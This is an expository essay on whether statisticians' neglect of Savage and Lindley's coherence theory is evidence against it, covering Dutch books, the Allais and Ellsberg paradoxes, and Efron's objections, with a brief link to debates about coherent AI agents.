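# Does Practitioners' Neglect of a Normative Theory Count as Evidence Against It? Coherence Theory, Statistics and AI Agents

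## Coherence theory and the statisticians who did not adopt it

Coherence theory is a normative theory of belief and choice, meaning that it concerns how people ought to reason and decide rather than how they do. On this view, a rational person's degrees of belief must obey the rules of probability, and their preferences must be consistent with maximizing expected utility, which is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The English philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti worked out the main ideas in the 1920s and 1930s. From the 1950s, the American statistician Leonard Savage and the British statistician Dennis Lindley argued that all of statistics should rest on these ideas.

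Economists accepted coherence theory almost at once. Most working statisticians never adopted it, or adopted only parts of it, and went on using significance tests and confidence intervals, which conflict with it. Statisticians handle uncertainty for a living, and this is the best-known theory of how to do so, but there is still no agreement on what their neglect of it shows.

### The parts of the theory

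Subjective probability is a number for how confident a particular person is in a proposition. In a 1959 London lecture, printed in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* by Savage, Bartlett and colleagues (1962), Savage explained the number in terms of betting. Someone who would offer odds of 3 to 1 on rain tomorrow, but no higher, has a probability of 3/4 for rain. Lindley (2000), in *The Philosophy of Statistics*, preferred a comparison with drawing balls from an urn. If rain seems as uncertain to you as drawing a red ball from an urn with 75 red balls in 100, your probability is 3/4. He wanted to separate the uncertainty from the value of the prize, since £10,000 is worth less to a winner who is fleeing a nuclear explosion.

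New evidence changes these numbers by Bayes' theorem. The probability of a hypothesis after the data come in is proportional to its probability beforehand (the prior) times the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true (the likelihood). In London, Savage gave the example of a random sample of 100 flies, six of them with red eyes, and a popular theory that about 1 percent of flies have red eyes. Suppose a biologist starts out 90 percent sure of the popular theory and gives the other 10 percent to a rival theory that the figure is 5 percent. Six red-eyed flies in a hundred are about 324 times as probable under the rival theory as under the popular one. She began with odds of 9 to 1 for the popular theory and ends with odds of about 36 to 1 against it.

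Utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, a book he first published in 1954, imagined a cook with five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Savage gave no numbers, but suppose the cook's utilities are the ones in brackets here:

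| Act | Egg is good | Egg is rotten | Expected utility, 5% chance rotten | Expected utility, 20% chance rotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelet (10) | no omelet, five eggs lost (0) | 9.5 | 8.0 |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash (9) | five-egg omelet, saucer to wash (7) | 8.9 | 8.6 |
| Throw away | five-egg omelet, good egg wasted (7) | five-egg omelet (8) | 7.05 | 7.2 |

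A cook who maximizes expected utility uses the bowl when the risk is 5 percent and the saucer when it is 20 percent. With these utilities, the cook switches at 12.5 percent.

Savage started from preferences between acts, rather than assuming that people already know how much an outcome is worth to them, such as 10 for a six-egg omelet. He thought an observer could in principle infer these preferences from choices, and he laid down axioms for them, of which three matter most.

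The first is completeness, which requires that of any two options, a person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Someone with job offers in Leeds and Lisbon may not say that the two can't be compared. Savage suggested a test for exact indifference: adding any bonus to one option, however small, should make the person prefer it. Someone who is just as undecided after the Leeds employer adds £5 to the salary is not indifferent by this test, and so violates completeness.

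Transitivity is simpler. Whoever prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa must prefer tea to cocoa.

The third axiom is the sure-thing principle, which Zappia (2021), in *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, gives in Savage's wording of 1967. If two acts have the same consequence in some circumstances, replacing that shared consequence with another shared one should not change the preference between them. Suppose a traveller prefers a coach trip to a boat trip, and both operators cancel and refund £50 if it rains. If both now raise the refund to £100, she should still prefer the coach, because rain makes no difference between the two tickets before or after the change. (The French economist Maurice Allais had already challenged this reasoning in 1953.)

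Savage defended the axioms partly by describing his own reactions, and did not claim to prove them. When he caught himself preferring f to g, g to h and h to f, he felt much the same discomfort as when he found that he believed a contradiction, and he found it easy to reverse one of the three preferences. He wanted the axioms chiefly "to police my own decisions for consistency". He admitted that he could not really refute someone who felt no such discomfort and preferred to follow their own taste.

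### From axioms to numbers

A representation theorem is a proof that preferences which obey certain axioms have a numerical description. If a person's preferences obey Savage's axioms (the three above and some more technical ones), there is a single probability function, and a utility function that is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, such that she prefers one act to another exactly when its expected utility is higher (Giocoli 2011, *From Wald to Savage*). She need not calculate anything or even have heard of utility, since the theorem concerns only the pattern of her preferences.

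The axioms matter in this dispute because anyone who rejects expected utility must reject at least one of them as a requirement of reason. Lindley complained that the great majority of statisticians never examined the axioms, and that some denied the conclusion without looking into the reasons for it.

Another argument for coherence is that incoherent odds expose a person to a sure loss. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to a person at her own odds, that together lose her money whatever happens. Suppose she gives rain tomorrow a probability of 60 percent and no rain also 60 percent. She will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and the same for a ticket worth £1 if it stays dry. She then spends £1.20 and collects £1 whatever the weather. De Finetti showed that a person is safe from every Dutch book if and only if her odds obey the rules of probability. Savage added in the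 London lecture that a coherent person may reasonably vary the odds with the size of the bet, so the stakes should be small, but still large enough to merit a moment's thought.

A money pump works in a similar way on preferences. Suppose a man prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea. He has a cup of cocoa and pays a penny to swap it for coffee, another to swap the coffee for tea, and a third to swap the tea for cocoa. He ends up with cocoa again and has lost three pence. Philosophers call this sequence of trades dominated, because keeping the cocoa and the money would have been better by his own standards whatever happened. He is certain to lose the money only if someone offers him every trade and he accepts them all.

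### Savage's plan for statistics

The statisticians whom Savage hoped to persuade thought of probability as long-run frequency, such as how often a coin lands heads. On their view, a hypothesis about a drug is either true or false, so it makes no sense to call it 80 percent probable. The followers of R. A. Fisher, and those of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, built methods that did not assign probabilities to hypotheses. A significance level is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the hypothesis is true. A 95 percent confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals would contain the true value in 95 percent of repetitions.

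Neither number is the probability that the hypothesis is true given the data, which is what a coherent person calculates. In the fly example, Bayes' theorem makes it irrelevant whether the biologist planned to count 100 flies or to keep counting until she had found six with red eyes, because the likelihoods are proportional. But a statistician who wants an unbiased estimate (one that is right on average over repetitions) has to know which plan she followed, because the usual estimate is 6/100 for the first and 5/99 for the second.

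Abraham Wald, a mathematician at Columbia University, brought the two traditions closer. He treated every statistical problem as a choice between actions. The statistician lists the possible actions and states of the world, assigns a loss to each combination, and compares rules for turning data into actions by their expected losses. The approach soon proved practical. In 1943 a US Navy captain complained that firing trials used far too many shells, and Wald devised a test in which the statistician decides after each observation whether to accept, reject or continue. American defence officials thought it useful enough to keep secret until 1945. As Giocoli recounts, Wald also proved that for any decision rule, some Bayesian rule (one that starts from a prior) does at least as well. Yet he treated priors as a mathematical tool and refused to assume that a statistician has one. Where no prior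 was available, he suggested the minimax rule, which is to choose the procedure whose worst expected loss is smallest.

Savage had worked in the same wartime group and took Wald's project further. He reasoned that statisticians need a full theory of rational action, including subjective probability, if they are to act well under uncertainty. At the start of *The Foundations of Statistics*, he granted that the success of the frequency school could count as evidence for the general view behind it. He concluded that anyone who rejected that view had to either discredit the school's procedures or show that they largely agreed with the alternative. Savage did not set out to overthrow the existing methods, and he promised to show that agreement.

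Savage failed to justify the frequentist procedures as he had promised. In a preface to *The Foundations of Statistics* dated June 1971, the year he died, he wrote that he had taken up one frequentist device after another in the second half of the book and admitted each time that "justification has not been found". He joked that only Freud could explain how the promise had survived so many revisions. By then he had turned to discrediting the procedures instead. He listed minimax rules, tolerance intervals and almost all tests based on tail areas as ill-founded, and attributed what success they had to accident and approximation.

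This position is consistent, but it does not resolve the concession of 1954. If a method's success is evidence for the view behind it, then calling that success accidental requires support beyond the method's failure to fit one's theory. Savage had told the International Congress of Mathematicians, in *Recent Tendencies in the Foundations of Statistics* (1958), that common sense and experience develop a science more securely than abstract principles could. He still believed that work on the foundations was already improving practice.

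### What statisticians used and what they left

The 1971 preface also records that frequentist schools still dominated statistics, though less completely than before. Zappia, summarizing the longer history, similarly writes that the Bayesian viewpoint spread slowly among statisticians and never became the dominant approach. Lindley, looking back in 2000 over fifty years in the field, found that even at a conference on Bayesian statistics, many participants did not fully appreciate the philosophy.

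Still, statisticians never neglected the theory entirely. Those of every school already used probabilities to describe the variation in their data, but they disagreed about whether to assign probabilities to the unknown quantity itself, such as the true effect of a drug. Many later did so and used Bayes' theorem as a working tool, but often not for Savage's reasons. Mayo (2012), a philosopher of science who defends frequentist methods, describes in the blog post *Dennis Lindley's "Philosophy of Statistics"* how much effort went into "default" priors that nobody meant as a statement of belief. The Bayesian statistician Andrew Gelman replied in the comments that he thinks of a prior as a soft constraint on a model, which sometimes approximates his rational degree of belief and sometimes does not.

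Such users dropped the part that makes the theory one of coherence, because they do not first ask what odds they would accept and then hold every later statement to those odds. Lindley thought incoherence was also the real trouble with significance levels and confidence intervals. Each may be unobjectionable on its own, but they do not combine by the rules of probability, and statisticians tend to study problems one at a time. Utility was even less welcome in scientific work. Fisher wanted to keep losses from error out of scientific inference, and said that science should not be confused with the business of the marketplace.

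A person can be a Bayesian in the everyday sense, with a prior and a posterior in every paper, and still neglect most of coherence theory. Counting Bayesian papers would therefore overstate how far the theory has spread.

### Two readings of the neglect

On the impracticality reading, coherence theory is correct, and statisticians neglected it because it is too difficult to follow. Its defenders acknowledged the difficulty. Savage wrote that the theory, taken to the limit, would require a person to choose one plan for the whole of life, covering every contingency, which he called ridiculous. People cannot even plan a picnic or play a game of chess this way. They must cut problems down to "small worlds" before they can apply the theory, and he knew of no complete rules for choosing these. He also conceded that most people's odds are vague, but so is the price at which they would sell their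 car, and nobody gives up the concept of price for that reason. Lindley argued similarly that someone who does not know how to measure the distance to the moon does not conclude that there is no such distance.

On the misdescription reading, statisticians neglected the theory because its idealizations misdescribe good reasoning. Mayo denies that scientists' methods are rough approximations to a Bayesian ideal. She thinks they assess how severely the data have tested a claim, and that the result need not behave like a probability. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, attacked the axioms more directly. Defenders usually say that people's violations of the axioms do not matter, because the axioms describe how people ought to choose. Shafer replied that Savage's own argument relies on assumptions that experiments have refuted. Others object to assigning each event a single probability. The statistician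 Peter Walley developed a system with an upper and a lower probability for each event, so that a person with little evidence can leave a gap between them. Lindley answered that he had yet to meet a problem in which the second number helped.

Both readings fit the fact that most statisticians did not adopt the theory, and statisticians' complaints, from the vagueness of priors to the subjectivity of the approach, support both. On the impracticality reading, a statistician with unlimited time and computing power should write down her full prior and her utilities and let the computer do the rest, while on the misdescription reading she would still have good reason to do something else. One could also accept each reading in part, holding for instance that priors are merely hard to obtain but that completeness was never a requirement of reason.

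The question has returned in the debate on AI agents because some researchers expect these agents to become coherent as they become more capable. They reason that incoherent agents expose themselves to sure losses. Statisticians are an awkward precedent for this view, since they are capable reasoners who heard the arguments for coherence and mostly carried on as before. How far the precedent applies to machines with far more computing power depends on which reading of the statisticians' response is right.

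## When a fact about practice can count against a norm

Both readings assume that what statisticians do can be evidence about how people ought to reason. A standard objection goes back to the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morals move from "is" to "ought" without explaining the step. Many philosophers have since held that no collection of facts entails a norm. For example, even if every driver in a town speeds, it does not follow that they should.

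The objection is right about entailment, so no survey of statisticians could prove that coherence is not a requirement of reason. But evidence can change how confident someone should be without proving anything. Suppose a guidebook recommends a ridge that all the local mountain guides avoid. The book could still be right, since the guides may have reasons unrelated to whether the ridge is a good route, but a sensible climber would want to know those reasons. Statisticians' neglect of coherence theory can count as evidence in the same way, provided something connects what they do with what is right.

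### Reflective equilibrium

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman proposed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that people justify rules of inference and particular inferences by adjusting them to each other. They amend a rule if it leads to an inference they cannot accept, and they give up an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. John Rawls later applied the method to ethics and called its end point reflective equilibrium. If Goodman was right, practice counts directly, because the inferences that people accept are part of what justifies the rules.

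It then matters whose inferences count. The British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that ordinary people's do. He compared finding norms of inference to writing a grammar, as Grüne-Yanoff, Marchionni and Moscati (2014) explain in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on limited rationality. A linguist starts with plausible rules for how to speak and revises them after finding that people speak differently.

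Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett had already found a problem with this approach in 1980. Many people believe, even after thinking it over, that a run of red at roulette makes black more likely on the next spin. If their reflective equilibrium justified the belief, the gambler's fallacy would be good reasoning. Stich and Nisbett concluded that justification depends on the reflective equilibrium of experts.

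Statisticians are experts on uncertainty, so this version seems to favour the misdescription reading. But as Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues report, the philosopher Paul Thagard objected in 1982 that it doesn't explain why the experts' equilibrium should count or how to settle disputes among them. The dispute over coherence is such a case. Savage and Lindley were experts just as Fisher and Neyman were, and we can't infer who reasoned better from the fact that Fisher and Neyman had more followers.

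People have cited expert practice both for and against expected utility theory since the eighteenth century. Daniel Bernoulli, the Swiss mathematician who introduced the theory in 1738, cited the decisions of businessmen, gamblers and insurers in its favour, while the Marquis de Condorcet cited the same kinds of people against it. Allais, who also opposed the theory, preferred to cite eminent scientists with a good knowledge of probability. Anyone who argues this way has to show that the experts succeed because of how they decide, and not through luck.

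Thagard wanted to judge methods of inference largely by whether they help people reach their goals. On that view, a method's popularity matters only as a sign that it gets good results. Popularity could be a sign of this if statisticians drop methods that fail them, but they can do so only if they find out about the failures.

### "Ought implies can"

A wider kind of reflective equilibrium also considers what people can do. According to a principle usually credited to Kant, ought implies can, so nobody has a duty to do the impossible. No one could satisfy Savage's axioms in every decision of a lifetime, as Savage admitted, so nobody has a duty to do so.

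Defenders of coherence can accept this and say that coherence is an ideal for people to approach. No surveyor measures a field without error, but a small error is better than a large one. This reply works only if being closer to coherence is better than being further away, which does not follow from full coherence being best. For example, someone who wants to cross a stream is better off staying on the bank than jumping halfway.

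The principle might also favour simpler norms. The economist Wade Hands, whose article Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues discuss, cautiously allows that rules of thumb could have an advantage over standard rational choice theory because people are better able to follow them. He finds the evidence for this weak so far.

### Counterexamples to a normative theory

Economists had to work out how facts could refute a norm when Allais attacked expected utility at a conference in Paris in 1952. Imagine that you will draw one of 100 numbered tickets, and that you can choose between gambles with these prizes, in millions:

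| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Many people prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain. They also prefer D to C, because a 10 percent chance of 5 million seems better than an 11 percent chance of 1 million. But tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so by the sure-thing principle those tickets should not affect either choice. On the other 11 tickets, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. Anyone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D.

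Savage gave the popular answers himself when Allais tried a version on him, and later decided he had made a mistake. Guala (1999), in *Economics and the Laboratory*, reconstructs the long debate over whether such answers are evidence against the theory or merely errors. Nobody seriously defended defining rationality as obedience to the axioms, which would make every counterexample an error by definition. Oskar Morgenstern, one of the founders of modern expected utility theory, held that the theory binds only those who have accepted it. Allais replied that the question was which theory to accept. He proposed to find people whom everyone considers rational on other grounds, such as having consistent goals and choosing suitable means, and to see how they choose between gambles.

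Savage gave a different answer in *The Foundations of Statistics*. If someone's preferences still conflict with the sure-thing principle after thorough deliberation, that person must abandon or modify the principle, because "that kind of discrepancy seems intolerable in a normative theory". Guala calls this a quasi-empirical test of rationality. A considered refusal to follow the norm can refute it, at least for the person who refuses, but first reactions don't count as evidence against it.

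Allais complained that Savage had applied the test unfairly by analysing the gambles only with his own theory, which made the popular answers look like mistakes. Guala concludes that people need to hear the reasoning on both sides, and that a counterexample must come with at least a sketch of a rival theory to explain why a sensible person might choose that way. Without one, nobody can tell a counterexample from an error. The complete theory can come later, and in Allais's case it took about thirty years.

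Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, tried to provide both the counterexample and the rival theory. In his example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The people he asked usually preferred betting on red to betting on black, but also preferred "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". The second choice only adds yellow as a winning color to both bets in the first, so these preferences violate the sure-thing principle too.

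Zappia (2016), in *Daniel Ellsberg and the Validation of Normative Propositions*, uses Ellsberg's doctoral thesis to show what Ellsberg thought this proved. Ellsberg admired Savage for letting readers refute the theory by examining their own reactions. Many of the people Ellsberg asked, including some decision theorists, kept to their choices after reconsidering them in light of the theory. He also proposed a rule for a person who cannot settle on one probability. For each act, she works out the best and worst expected results over all the probabilities she finds reasonable, then weights the two according to how optimistic she is.

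The Bayesian decision theorist Howard Raiffa replied that people who made Ellsberg's choices would follow the theory once they learned it. This became the accepted view, and interest in the paradox faded until the 1980s. Zappia quotes the economist Mark Machina's later explanation that researchers at the time were "helpless" to address the problem. If that is right, decision theorists neglected Ellsberg's objection for about twenty years because they lacked the mathematics to deal with it. Their neglect was poor evidence against Ellsberg, which is a reason for caution about using statisticians' neglect as evidence against Savage.

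Statisticians meet Guala's condition, since Fisher, Neyman and Pearson had both methods and reasons for them, but it is harder to show that they meet Savage's. If Lindley was right that the great majority never examined the axioms, most statisticians cannot have rejected them after thorough deliberation.

The decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa has turned Savage's idea into a definition. A choice is irrational for a person if she would regret it, or feel embarrassed by it, after someone explained the analysis to her without giving her any new facts. The man who pays to go round in a circle from cocoa to cocoa would probably want to correct himself, so he is irrational by this test, and Ellsberg's stubborn gamblers are not. The test is useful because it separates behaviour that a theorist can hope to change by teaching from behaviour that will persist. It also makes rationality depend on the person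 and on the quality of the explanation. Someone may feel no regret because she did not follow the argument, or say that she regrets her choice because a professor is looking at her. (Experimenters have tried versions of the test since the 1960s.)

### How scientists argue

In "Why I Am Not a Bayesian", a chapter of *Theory and Evidence* (1980), the American philosopher Clark Glymour objected that Bayesians offer a theory of how one person's beliefs should change, but they need to explain why certain scientific arguments are good. A physicist who argues for a theory is trying to convince anyone who accepts her premises, so her own state of mind is irrelevant. Glymour granted that one can nearly always fit a piece of scientific reasoning to Bayes' theorem by choosing suitable degrees of belief afterwards, but he thought that one learned nothing from doing so.

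His best-known objection concerns old evidence. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more each century than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity gives the right amount, and physicists counted this as strong support for it. In symbols, Bayes' theorem for a theory T and evidence E is

P(T | E) = P(E | T) × P(T) / P(E).

If Einstein was already certain of the orbit, then P(E) and P(E | T) are both 1, so P(T | E) equals P(T). On this calculation, the orbit gave him no reason to become more confident in T, even though the argument from it is one of the most admired in physics.

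Bayesians have made two main replies. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach argued that one should ask how probable the orbit would be for someone who did not yet know about it. This gives the right result, but it is hard to say what Einstein would have believed in 1915 if nobody had ever noticed the anomaly. Daniel Garber suggested in 1983 that Einstein became more confident in his theory in 1915 because he learned that it implied the known orbit.

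Garber's reply is more plausible as history. But a fully coherent person already knows everything her theories imply, so Garber has to give up part of the ideal to explain the argument. This makes Glymour's objection better evidence for the misdescription reading than neglect is. The objection applies whether or not physicists had heard of Bayesian theory or found it too laborious.

### Four kinds of neglect

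How much evidence neglect provides against a theory depends on why practitioners neglect it. Statisticians who never came across the axioms would have neglected the theory whether it was right or wrong, so their neglect is no evidence either way.

Others would have liked to use the theory but could not specify the priors or do the calculations. Their inability shows that the theory is hard to use. It counts against the norm only if "ought" implies "can", and even then only against the claim that everyone has a duty to be fully coherent.

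Habit and incentives are harder to judge. If journals expect significance tests and lecturers teach what they learned as students, a method can survive for decades without being any good. But a habit may also survive because it works. In a field where mistakes soon become obvious, such as the inspection of artillery shells, long use is some evidence that a method works.

Neglect of a theory is most informative when practitioners have considered the theory and rejected it. Someone who understands the theory, could use it and still declines has in effect taken Savage's test. Even then, it is a mistake just to count the people who reject it. If a hundred students reject priors because Fisher told them to, we don't have a hundred independent pieces of evidence. And once we know someone's reason for rejecting the theory, we can examine the reason itself.

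An observer can easily mistake good judgement for ignorance or habit. In *Beware the Normative Fallacy*, an article on software engineering research, Becker (2020) imagines a team with 20 bugs to fix, one critical and 19 severe. The team considers the critical bug as important as four severe ones. One plan has a 90 percent chance of fixing the critical bug, and the other has a 33 percent chance of fixing all 20. Measured in critical bugs, the first plan has an expected value of 0.9 and the second about 1.9, so a researcher might call a team irrational for choosing the first. But the team may expect to learn something from the critical bug that helps with the rest, or may find the first plan easier to explain to clients. Becker suspects that practitioners who ignore new methods from universities often have good reasons, but does not measure how often.

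The team's reasons are no objection to expected utility, because a coherent team would include them in its calculation. The researcher has applied the right theory to the wrong description of the problem. Crupi and Girotto (2014), in *From is to ought, and back*, find that many disputes in the psychology of reasoning are of this kind. Anyone who calls a response irrational has to choose the right norm, translate both the problem and the response into its terms, and show that the translated response breaks the norm. In one well-known experiment, people chose which further probability they would like to know to help them decide between two diagnoses. Psychologists used to say that people chose irrelevant information, until Crupi and two colleagues argued in 2009 that the usual choice was the best one for a Bayesian. Others disputed the new analysis but did not try to defend the original criticism.

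A statistician who seems to neglect coherence theory may likewise be following it, but on a problem that the critic has described badly. If so, there is less neglect to explain.

### The inference in numbers

The effect of neglect on a person's confidence can be worked out with some made-up numbers. Suppose she starts with a probability of 0.50 that coherence theory is right. She thinks that statisticians were 80 percent likely to neglect it if it is right, because it is so hard to use, and 95 percent likely if it is wrong. By Bayes' theorem, her new probability is

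(0.50 × 0.80) / (0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.95) ≈ 0.46.

She expected neglect either way, so it hardly changes her mind.

Now suppose that using the theory becomes much cheaper, for instance because computers improve, and that statisticians go on neglecting it. If the theory is right, she would expect many of them to take it up, so she gives continued neglect a probability of only 30 percent. If it is wrong, she gives continued neglect 80 percent. Her probability falls to

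(0.457 × 0.30) / (0.457 × 0.30 + 0.543 × 0.80) ≈ 0.24.

Most of this fall comes from the figure of 30 percent, which assumes that habits and incentives are weak. If she thinks that journals and textbooks would probably keep the old methods going even if the theory were right, she might choose 70 percent, and then she ends up at 0.42. Someone who found the axioms convincing from the start would also keep most of her confidence:

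| Starting probability | Continued neglect if theory is right | Continued neglect if theory is wrong | Probability after early neglect | Probability after continued neglect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 30% | 80% | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| 0.50 | 70% | 80% | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| 0.90 | 30% | 80% | 0.88 | 0.74 |

Hume's objection affects the choice of these percentages. Someone who sees no connection between what statisticians do and what is right should use the same percentage in both cases, and then no amount of neglect would change the result.

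Using Bayes' theorem to support Bayesian theory would be circular, but here the calculation counts against the theory, and Bayesians have little ground to object because they accept the theorem. Critics can use it too, since it follows from the rules of probability alone and accepting it doesn't commit them to completeness or to maximizing expected utility. Even someone who refuses to give the theory a starting probability can note that, on the first set of figures, continued neglect is about 2.7 times as likely if the theory is wrong as if it is right.

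### Law and tool

One might also object that neglect can't refute a theory like coherence theory. In *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2018) distinguishes between tools and laws. A tool is a method that people can choose whether to use, while a law applies to every method, whether or not anyone finds it useful. For example, no heat engine can be more efficient than an ideal Carnot engine. Nobody can build a Carnot engine, but this is no objection to thermodynamics. Yudkowsky thinks that Bayesian reasoning sets a similar limit, and that people who are incoherent in some way are following a corresponding kind of dominated strategy, whatever method they use.

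His main example is a maze. Every maze has a shortest path, but a walker with a poor memory may do better to keep her left hand on the wall and follow it to the exit. If the owner tells her that the next right turn is on the shortest path, she should still turn left, because leaving the wall once could send her round in circles forever. The idea of a shortest path is still useful to her, because she can see from it that there is room for improvement, and it might inspire her to write a phone app that maps the maze.

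This example is the most persuasive case for the impracticality reading, with significance tests playing the part of the hand on the wall. It also shows how one step towards the ideal can make things worse. But a law in this sense only describes. As Yudkowsky points out, the shortest path is best only for a walker who cares about nothing but distance and does not, say, need to avoid stairs. Similarly, the theorems about dominated strategies are useful as advice only to people who want to avoid such strategies and can do so. Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" is therefore a problem for defenders of coherence too. Although statisticians' neglect of a theorem cannot count against the theorem itself, it can count against the claim that the theorem's assumptions fit the problems they face.

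The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2017) argues that the theorems' assumptions rarely fit practical problems. The theorems require a complete set of hypotheses and all the logical relations between them. People seldom have these, so it is often unclear whether they followed the law. Compiling them also takes time and effort, which a good decision-maker tries to save.

In an online exchange about this argument, one defender suggested that people could update as they notice the logical relations. Suppose someone thinks it 98 percent likely that California will be a US state in 2100, and also 98 percent likely that the United States will exist then. She treats the two as independent until she notices that the first implies the second. She then rules out the case in which California is a US state but the United States no longer exists. Her probabilities become 97.96 percent that California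 will be a US state and 99.96 percent that the United States will exist.

nostalgebraist tried this on longer chains. With ten claims, each implying the next and each starting at 70 percent, the last one comes out at 99.988 percent, although the person has learned nothing new about the world. One can blame the starting point, since a coherent person would never have treated the claims as independent. But the rule is supposed to help people who have not yet noticed all the connections.

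Another defender in the exchange appealed to Wald's result that, with some caveats, every undominated policy is Bayesian for some prior. This is a strong reason to take the law seriously. But the prior need not be one that anybody believes, and a policy based on an absurd prior can be undominated and still give terrible answers for years.

Other critics deny that methods succeed only to the extent that they approximate Bayes. They point to least squares, the usual way of fitting a line to data. The Gauss–Markov theorem shows that, under certain assumptions, least squares gives the most precise of all estimates that are unbiased and linear in the data, and the proof uses no prior. A Bayesian can get the same line from a prior spread evenly over all real numbers, but such a prior has no finite total, so it is not a probability distribution and cannot be anyone's coherent belief. Defenders of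 the law can say that least squares works because it is close to what a Bayesian with a very wide prior would do. Their critics answer that nobody would choose that prior without already knowing which answer it had to produce.

If the defenders are right, the methods that statisticians kept should do well where they come close to some reasonable Bayesian answer, and cause avoidable losses where they do not. If the critics are right, some of these methods should do well even where no reasonable prior would lead to them.

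## What statisticians said, and what they did when computing became cheap

The most direct way to learn why statisticians neglected coherence theory is to ask them. Bradley Efron, a statistician at Stanford University, gave his answer in a talk to a conference of Bayesians, which he published as *Why Isn't Everyone a Bayesian?* (1986). But people can be wrong about their own reasons, so it also helps to look at what statisticians did a few years later, when new simulation methods made Bayesian calculations far easier. If the difficulty of the calculations had been the obstacle, statisticians should then have taken up the theory, or at least the parts that had become easier to apply.

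### Efron's reasons and Lindley's reply

Efron argued mainly from practical examples in which Fisher's methods gave an answer easily and Bayesian methods did not. In the last example, the quantity of interest was the product of two unknown numbers. A frequentist can multiply the two estimates and work out how much the result would vary over repetitions, but a Bayesian needs a prior, and the obvious prior for expressing ignorance about the two numbers can imply an opinion about their product that she never meant to express. If she knows only that both numbers lie between 0 and 1 and treats every pair of values as equally likely, she commits herself to a 60 percent probability that the product is below 0.25.

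Efron ended by listing four advantages of the frequentist schools. Fisher's methods were easy to use and gave answers almost automatically. Frequentists paid more attention to the work that comes before inference, such as building a model. They could solve an interesting part of a complicated problem separately. Finally, they had taken "the high ground of scientific objectivity". Efron did not think any of these advantages was insurmountable, but he expected Bayesians to need a lot more work on all four before Lindley's prediction of a Bayesian twenty-first century could come true.

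The third advantage is easiest to see in an example from Efron's later lecture, *A 250-Year Argument* (2013). Twenty-two students have each taken two tests, and someone wants to know how strongly the scores are correlated. The usual model has five unknowns, namely two averages and three numbers for the spread of the scores and the relation between them. A frequentist can use a method designed for the correlation alone, but a Bayesian has to start with a prior for all five unknowns.

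Five comments on Efron's article appeared in the same issue of the journal, and Efron called Lindley's a brutal attack. The blog post *The Efron transition?* quotes Lindley dismissing the product example as typical of impractical discussions and complaining that it was full of Greek letters. Lindley thought that most statisticians knew only a parody of Bayesian reasoning, which "just adds a woolly prior to the sampling-theory paraphernalia", and that they rejected the real theory because they saw that the parody was absurd. He still held this view in 2000. Mayo's *Dennis Lindley's "Philosophy of Statistics"* quotes him from that year insisting that the full Bayesian approach requires a drastic change in how one thinks about statistical methods.

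If Lindley was right, most statisticians neglected the theory out of ignorance, and their neglect is little evidence against it. But Efron knew the theory well and later helped to popularize a partly Bayesian method, so we have to judge his reasons on their merits.

### Efron's later position

Efron warmed to Bayesian methods over the years, but readers of *The Efron transition?* disagreed about whether he had changed his mind. Stephen Martin thought that Efron had moved in three decades from calling Bayesian methods less practical to recommending them. Another reader objected, citing a 2013 article in which Efron said he certainly used Bayesian analysis when he had genuine prior information. Without it, he was cautious and checked the results with other methods, usually frequentist ones. Gelman replied that he had had such information in nearly every problem he had worked on, so following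 Efron's rule would mean using Bayesian methods often.

Efron liked to illustrate genuine prior information with a story about a physicist who was expecting twin boys. She asked him how likely it was that they were identical. Her doctor had told her that a third of twin births are identical, so the odds of identical twins started at 1 to 2. Identical twins are always the same sex and fraternal twins are the same sex half the time, so learning that both were boys doubled the odds, and Efron told her that the chance was 50 percent. Frequentists can accept this calculation because the doctor's figure presumably came from records of many births.

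Without the doctor's figure, a Bayesian might treat every proportion of identical twins as equally likely, which makes the answer two-thirds. (Efron's lecture gives 61.4 percent, because he averaged over the possible proportions without letting the sonogram change how likely each one was.) The physicist's answer would then change because of a prior that nobody had evidence for. Efron was still wary of such priors in 2013.

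Efron said in a 2004 address to the American Statistical Association, printed as *Bayesians, Frequentists, and Scientists* (2005), that using Bayes' rule doesn't make someone a Bayesian, but always using it does. He came to use it more often without accepting that he always should. His change of mind is therefore good evidence that Bayes' rule is useful, but weak evidence for coherence theory.

### Costs and objections of principle

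Robert Kass, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, has spent much of his career developing and promoting Bayesian methods, but he sees no problem with being Bayesian in one analysis and frequentist in the next, a view he calls statistical pragmatism. In *Comment*, a reply to Efron, Kass (2010) considered decision theory highly relevant to clinical trials, because their results determine how doctors treat a large population. But in his own field, neuroscience, he found statistical results to be rough intermediate steps in a longer argument. He and his colleagues once used more than a dozen analyses, some of them meticulous, to study 84 neurons in monkeys. They summed up their main finding in one sentence, that a certain kind of activity developed faster after one type of cue than after another.

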